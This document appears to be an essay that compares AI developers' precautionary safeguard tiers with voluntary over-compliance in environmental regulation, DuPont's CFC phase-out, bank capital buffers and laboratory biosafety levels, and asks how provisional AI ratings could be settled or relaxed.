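If the target is *k* standard deviations below the limit, lowering the target by another tonne reduces the expected penalty by $10,000 × φ(*k*) / 20, where φ(*k*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *k*. The mill should keep lowering its target until this saving falls to $50, which happens when *k* is about 1.66 and the target is about 33 tonnes below the limit.

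| Chance that the regulator acts | Standard deviation | Best target | Months in violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20 tonnes | 67 tonnes | 4.8% |
| 10% | 20 tonnes | 59 tonnes | 2.1% |
| 5% | 10 tonnes | 80 tonnes | 2.1% |

If the state fines a neighbour and the mill doubles its estimate of the risk, the mill lowers its target from 67 to 59 tonnes, even though it was usually well within the limit already. If the mill can make its treatment more consistent, it can safely aim closer to the limit.

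Shimshack and Ward found evidence of this mechanism. They used each mill's past variation to estimate its risk of an accidental violation. For organic waste, mills at greater risk responded more strongly to a neighbour's fine. For solids, a mill's risk of exceeding its solids limit made no clear difference to its response. But treatment removes both pollutants together, and solids fell most at mills in danger of exceeding their organic waste limit. The mechanism explains why the margin widens after a fine, but Shimshack and Ward did not try to explain why average discharges were already so low.

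### Does the same reasoning apply to capability tests?

Like a mill, an AI developer with imprecise measurements needs a safety margin, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to provide one. But a mill knows how much its discharges vary because it measures them every month, while a developer never observes a model's true uplift and can only guess how far off its tests are.

The bigger difference is that the state sets the mill's limit and fines the mill for exceeding it. In the example, a mill that expected no penalty would have no financial reason to keep a margin. An AI developer writes its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, so its margin depends on its conscience, reputation and fear of lawsuits or future laws.

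A mill also reduces its legal risk with every tonne of pollution it cuts, but a developer may increase its legal risk by giving a model a precautionary rating, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Fines would therefore encourage developers to be cautious only if used to enforce a rule-out test.

The mills over-complied partly in response to an existing rule, and did so more when the state enforced it. Their over-compliance neither led to a binding rule nor replaced one. Shimshack and Ward (2005) earlier found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year. If AI developers respond the same way, a single penalty under California's SB 53 could affect many companies besides the one that pays it.

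### The 33/50 programme

In February 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The national goals were to reduce releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies could set their own targets or none at all, and could drop out without penalty. In return for taking part, the EPA offered them publicity, certificates and technical help.

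According to the EPA's *33/50 Program: The Final Record* (1999), only 13% of eligible companies joined the program (1,294 of 10,167), but they accounted for 62% of the 1988 releases. *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?* (Arora and Cason, 1996) found that large firms with the greatest releases were the most likely to join. *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, an earlier article by the same economists in the magazine *Resources*, reported that industries with high spending on advertising or research joined more often. The EPA's recruiting effort also mattered. At one point, up to 60% of the companies it approached first and consulted extensively had joined, compared with less than 15% of those it contacted later and less often.

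The EPA reached its 50% goal a year early. Its figures on the targeted chemicals include waste that factories sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal.

| Change in releases | 1988–1990, before the programme | 1990–1995 | 1988–1995 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted chemicals, companies that joined | −20% | −55% | −64% |
| Targeted chemicals, companies that did not | −7% | −36% | −40% |
| Other chemicals, all companies | −14% | −25% | −36% |

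The companies that joined cut their releases much more than the others, but they had already been doing so before the programme existed, so they may have planned to cut anyway. Because the EPA measured progress from 1988, it also counted reductions that the programme could not have caused. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, found that about 40% of the reductions up to 1992 came before the programme started, and that companies outside it had made about 26% of them.

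The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, also helped by requiring an end to the production of two of the 17 chemicals. One of these, an industrial solvent, accounted for about a fifth of the total reduction. Releases of the other 15 still fell by half.

### Did the programme itself make a difference?

Economists have disagreed for years about whether the programme reduced pollution. According to Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Khanna and Damon found in 1999 that it had done so significantly, but Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappeared after they accounted for changes over time.

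Innes and Sam studied 319 manufacturers and found that joining the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program reduced pollution. They also found that regulators later scrutinised participants less under the Clean Air Act, and that companies joined partly because they expected this, although the EPA had said that joining would bring no such relief. Arora and Cason had seen no sign of leniency under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Eight of the 23 companies fined under that law in 1993 were participants, and those eight received the highest fines.

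Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, compared 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had joined the programme. Some facilities had made their own commitment to it and others had not. Releases fell, but the decline was not associated with making a commitment.

This is good evidence that signing up made little difference to a facility's pollution. It is weaker evidence about the whole programme, because a company's headquarters might have told all its facilities to cut pollution, and comparing facilities within the same company would miss that. Vidovic and Khanna cite a study by Bi and Khanna that also included facilities of companies outside the programme and did find a significant effect.

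The programme may have sped up some reductions, but nobody has established by how much. Participants still had to obey every environmental law, so it did not replace a binding rule. The binding limits on some of the same chemicals came from outside the programme.

The effect of precautionary ratings is hard to measure for the same reason. Anthropic might have built its classifiers without a safety framework, and the companies that publish frameworks may be the ones that would have been careful anyway. Economists studying 33/50 could compare thousands of companies, because the law required both participants and non-participants to report their releases to a public database. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and they don't report any common measure of how well their safeguards work.

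Some of the programme's apparent effect may have come from that database. When the first figures came out, the chemical company Monsanto discovered it was one of the largest polluters in the country. It pledged to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992, though it was not violating any standard. AI developers might similarly be required to publish how long outside testers need to find a universal jailbreak, or how much of a model's traffic the safeguards screen. Comparable figures would also put pressure on the least careful developers, who are the least likely to volunteer.

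### DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974, two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the world's largest producer, pledged to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

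This was an if-then commitment with a positive-proof rule, and DuPont did not act on it for 13 years. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont helped pay for research during that time, but urged lawmakers to wait two or three years for the results and warned that restrictions would harm the economy. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a lobby group to resist them. It also stopped funding its research on substitutes, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained available.

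DuPont changed course in 1986 and supported international limits on CFC production, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then it had a commercial reason. CFCs had become less profitable after the United States restricted their use in spray cans, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. But customers would buy the substitutes only if governments limited CFCs. DuPont also wanted the limits to cover its foreign competitors, since US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American restrictions, while European companies carried on as before.

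In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont supported it, partly because it preferred a moderate treaty to a stricter American law. But when three senators asked the company to stop making CFCs, its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused. In a letter of 4 March 1988, quoted in the campaign paper *Du Pont*, he wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

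Eleven days later, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Earlier models had predicted such losses only in the long term. On 24 March, DuPont called for a complete end to the most damaging CFCs and said the treaty's 50% cut was too weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

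### Science or profit?

DuPont said it had acted on the science alone. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this, arguing that the company had already committed to substitutes in 1986 and knew the panel's findings would bring stricter rules anyway. A manager at its British rival ICI also saw the announcement as no great change.

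The two explanations are compatible. The panel's report explains why DuPont acted in late March after refusing three weeks earlier, and the prospect of selling substitutes explains why it could afford to. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas set the turn of the century as the target for the phase-out, so DuPont could keep selling CFCs for about another twelve years. The promise was still risky, because substitutes for refrigeration and other key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

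### How the treaty tightened

In June 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the industry's position critical to this agreement, along with the stronger scientific evidence, because DuPont's announcement had shown governments that a complete phase-out was feasible. Funding also mattered, because developing countries had objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. Richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help them. In 1991, DuPont urged the EPA to move faster, and President George H. W. Bush later brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995.

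DuPont did not get everything it wanted from the stricter rules. Congress taxed the extra profits that companies could make as CFCs became scarce. It also restricted HCFCs, substitutes that damage the ozone layer less. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with them. Electronics companies, among DuPont's most profitable CFC customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for the company's replacement.

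Here, a voluntary step did help bring about a stricter binding rule, but the treaty already existed and included a way to tighten its limits as the science developed. A developer that applies extra safeguards today has no comparable AI treaty to strengthen.

DuPont's decision was also less precautionary than it looks, because the independent Ozone Trends Panel had measured the damage by March 1988 and DuPont was keeping its old promise to stop once there was proof. The precautionary choice would have been to cut production in the 1970s, when the danger was still a theory. AI developers that give precautionary ratings are acting at that earlier stage, which is more cautious but, as Anthropic found, less persuasive to governments. A similar independent body that assessed dangerous capabilities across all developers would give governments better grounds to act than a company's statement about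 its own model.

This commercial incentive applies only partly to AI developers. DuPont could profit from a CFC ban because it expected to sell the replacement. An AI developer sells much the same model with or without safeguards, so a binding rule benefits it mainly by raising its rivals' costs, as in Denicolò's model. The CFC case also suggests that companies will support strict rules where they already have an affordable alternative. Developers have cheap classifiers for biological weapons but no affordable way to protect a model from the most capable state-backed thieves, so governments should expect less help from them in writing rules against model theft.

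## Bank capital and laboratory containment above the minimum

Like the paper mills, large banks go well beyond their legal requirements, in their case by holding more capital than the minimum. But investors watch how close each bank is to its minimum, so in 2020 banks were reluctant to use a safety margin even after regulators told them they could. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have relaxed precautions more successfully because they have procedures for doing so as they learn more about a microbe.

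### How bank capital works

A bank lends money that comes mostly from depositors and other creditors. The rest, called capital, comes from its shareholders. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the loss first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors' money is at risk.

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, agreed on stricter standards known as Basel III. The main measure is a bank's best-quality capital as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The minimum is 4.5%, but banks are supposed to hold a further 2.5% as a buffer, which makes the target 7%. The banks whose failure would do the most damage need up to 2.5 percentage points more.

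The buffer is meant to let banks absorb losses in a bad year and keep lending, so a bank may fall below 7%, but it then faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. Any capital above the buffer is headroom, which a bank holds by choice.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion in loans, all counted at full weight, and €9.5 billion in capital, so its capital ratio is 9.5%. A recession costs it €3 billion, and the ratio falls to about 6.5%. If the bank is willing to use its buffer, it can keep lending €100 billion. If it wants to stay at 7% and can't raise new capital, it has to shrink its loans to about €93 billion (6.5 / 0.07). If its investors expect 9%, it has to shrink them to about €72 billion. When banks won't use their buffers, these cuts in lending make the recession worse.

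### Meeting the rules years early

Supervisors phased in the buffer between 2016 and January 2019, but the large banks met the full target long before the phase-in ended. In June 2011, they were €485.6 billion short of it. The gap was €15.1 billion by the end of 2013 and €3.9 billion at the next count, according to the trade newspaper Investment Executive. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2016) shows that all 100 large international banks in its sample met the target by the end of 2015, including the surcharges for the most important ones. Their average ratio was 11.8%, compared with a highest target of 9.5%. The average had reached 13.9% by June 2025, according to the Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*.

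Benjamin Cohen of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) examined 82 large banks in *How have banks adjusted to higher capital requirements?* (2013) and found that they had raised their capital ratios mostly by keeping more of their profits, rather than by cutting lending as some people had feared. Lending grew on average, though more slowly at European banks.

Investors were part of the reason for the hurry. The Star's *Top EU banks have Basel capital shortfall of 70 billion euros* (2013) reported that markets and regulators were both pressing banks to comply early, so that investors would trust them enough to buy their bonds and shares. Caruana, who ran the BIS, also credited both market pressure and regulation in *What are capital markets telling us about the banking sector?* (2016), and thought investors had become much more willing to punish banks that looked short of capital.

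Banks were also responding to the coming law. *The Impact of the Basel III Reforms in the United States*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that American banks whose capital ratios would look worse under the new rules raised those ratios more than other banks did. They did this before regulators had published the American version of the rules, apparently because they already knew roughly what it would contain. Much of the early adoption was therefore preparation for a binding rule with a known number and date, whereas AI developers who applied stricter safeguards in 2025 had no such number or date to prepare for.

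### A buffer that banks avoided using

In spring 2020, the pandemic gave the buffers their first serious test. The Basel Committee encouraged banks to use them, and in June it called a measured reduction "both anticipated and appropriate". But the Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) reports that only two of 232 banks used their buffers at any point in the first half of 2020, and one of those had already been using them before the pandemic.

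That alone doesn't show reluctance, because most banks had no need to use their buffers. Governments were supporting borrowers, and supervisors had restricted dividends and lowered some requirements. Researchers therefore looked at whether banks lent less when they were close to the buffer, as one would expect if they were trying to stay out of it.

The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) brings together studies of bank headroom and lending. In the euro area, the quarter of banks with the least headroom cut their lending to companies by about 3.5 percentage points relative to other banks. In the United States, banks with below-average headroom held back lending to small and medium-sized firms and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to end the relationship. But another American study, with a broader set of banks, found no significant link between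 headroom and lending. The Committee's own analysis of up to 152 banks found a link, but it disappeared once the analysis accounted for other differences between the banks.

In the euro area evidence, closeness to the buffer explained the results, and low capital by itself did not. This counts against the possibility that weak banks lend less simply because they are weak. Because the studies conflict, I think it is at most probable that banks were avoiding the buffer.

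In the Committee's 2021 survey, a third of supervisors thought stigma made banks reluctant to use their buffers, since investors might see using a buffer as a sign of weakness and charge the bank more to borrow. A fifth thought banks were saving capital for losses still to come. Jones (2021) reported that Victoria Saporta of the Bank of England also raised the possibility of stigma, after UK lenders had been reluctant to use buffers despite official encouragement.

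Another explanation is that banks must also meet a separate limit on total borrowing, which does not depend on how risky their assets are. The Basel Committee calculated that about half of 144 banks could not have used their whole buffer without breaking this limit, and about a tenth could not have used any of it.

Formally lowering a requirement seems to have worked better than telling banks they could go below it. Regulators are meant to raise one part of the buffer system, the countercyclical buffer, when lending grows too fast and lower it when trouble comes. Eight countries had one in place or had announced one before the pandemic, and seven of them cut it in early 2020. The Committee found that reductions in capital requirements helped banks to keep lending, although the evidence for this buffer was weaker. A bank that holds less capital after such a cut is still above the lowered requirement,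 so it has less to explain to its investors.

### Does a margin become the new minimum?

An older American rule shows the same tendency. Regulators call a bank "well capitalised" if its total capital ratio is at least 10%, and "adequately capitalised" if it is between 8% and 10%. At the end of 2005, many banks had ratios just above 10%. Adequately capitalised banks face some restrictions on taking deposits, but the clustering suggests that banks had come to see "adequate" as a rating to avoid.

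The voluntary part of a bank's margin, by contrast, can shrink when requirements rise. Juselius, Ponte Marques and Tarashev (2025), in *Banks' regulatory risk tolerance*, followed 34 large American and euro area banks before and after the financial crisis. As requirements rose, the banks reduced the headroom they aimed for by about 2 percentage points on average, so their capital ratios rose 25% less than they would have with unchanged headroom. The cuts were largest at banks whose requirements had risen most.

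So margins don't always become minimums. The buffer became one in practice because it had a published number, and anyone could see which banks were below it. The headroom above the buffer had no published number, and banks quietly gave some of it up when legal requirements rose.

AI safeguard tiers share some of the features that made the capital buffer hard to reduce. "High" and "ASL-3" are public labels, and a developer that removed one from its best model would have to explain why. OpenAI soon applied its High rating for biology routinely, and Google DeepMind kept its weapons safeguards on a model that fell below its alert threshold. But the models were also becoming more capable, which is reason enough to keep the safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much fear of looking careless contributed.

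There is less sign of a new minimum across the industry. Investors can compare banks by a single ratio that supervisors check, but no such figure exists for AI safeguards. xAI released Grok 4 without announcing a stricter tier, and there is no evidence that investors or customers punished it. If anything, customers whose work gets blocked would welcome fewer safeguards.

The comparison also fails because the two margins serve different purposes. A bank's capital buffer is meant to be drawn down, so a bank that refuses to use it defeats its purpose, whereas running a classifier doesn't deplete it. Making a safeguard tier permanent would block some legitimate work and use computing power, but that may be justified if the models remain near the threshold.

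### How laboratories choose a level

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for microbes. The American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, comes from two government health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It has four levels:

| Level | Typical microbes | Typical precautions |
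| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Basic good practice |
| 2 | Cause disease of moderate hazard | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates splashes or droplets |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Controlled airflow, all open work in safety cabinets |
| 4 | Often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment | Full-body suits or sealed cabinets, isolated facility |

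To choose the containment level, staff first assess how dangerous the microbe is, then what they plan to do with it, since growing large amounts or creating a fine spray is riskier than testing a small sample. They also consider the training of the people doing the work, and biosafety specialists review the plan. When information is incomplete, the manual advises caution.

For close relatives of level 4 microbes, the manual goes further and sets out something like a rule-out test. Laboratories must handle such a microbe at level 4 until they have enough data to confirm that level or assign another. The important difference from most AI frameworks is that the first rating is provisional and someone is expected to settle it.

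Laboratories can also set different containment levels for different tasks. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the CDC recommended level 2 for routine tests on patient samples but level 3 for growing the virus. Hospitals could therefore test patients without using one of the few level 3 laboratories. Trusted access to AI is similar, but its safeguards vary more by user than by task. A laboratory's safety staff can inspect the work in person, while an AI developer has to rely on what a customer says about the purpose of a request.

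### How scientists relaxed the rules on gene splicing

The best-known precaution that scientists imposed on themselves and later mostly lifted concerned *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to insert genes from other organisms into it. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or a new disease, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments.

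After a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, the NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment and banned some outright. They also required weakened bacteria for many experiments, so that any that escaped would be unlikely to survive. Nobody had yet shown that the experiments were dangerous.

Later evidence was mostly reassuring. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign genes would not turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic. To test the risk directly, researchers working under the strictest containment put the genes of a mouse virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself.

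The NIH, advised by a standing committee, began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in January 1979, two and a half years after issuing them. By the early 1980s, most work with the bacterial strain E. coli K-12 needed only minimal containment. The committee had consisted mainly of scientists, so critics could fairly object that researchers were helping to loosen their own restrictions. But the NIH, which made the decision, was not selling the results, and it had to publish its proposals and hear objections.

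### Why provisional AI tiers tend to stay

Anthropic never settled its provisional rating of Claude Opus 4, and neither it nor OpenAI has specified what result would end such a rating in biology.

These ratings mostly lack two things the gene-splicing rules had: a body outside the individual laboratories that could change them, and experiments designed to test the specific fear behind them. AI developers could agree in advance which laboratory trial, with what result, would justify removing a biology tier. Experience with bank buffers suggests that an outside body should also announce the change for all comparable models at once, so that no developer risks looking careless by going first.

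This would work less well for AI than it did for bacteria. K-12 was much the same organism in 1979 as in 1976, so each new experiment could build on earlier evidence. A finding about one AI model may not hold for its successor, and attackers may find better ways to use the old model, whereas the bacteria had no users trying to make them more dangerous.

A developer can therefore lift a precaution more easily for one kind of request than for a whole model. If a trial shows that answers to some class of biology questions give novices no useful help, the developer can stop blocking those questions and keep the tier's other safeguards. It would still need to repeat the trial on later models.
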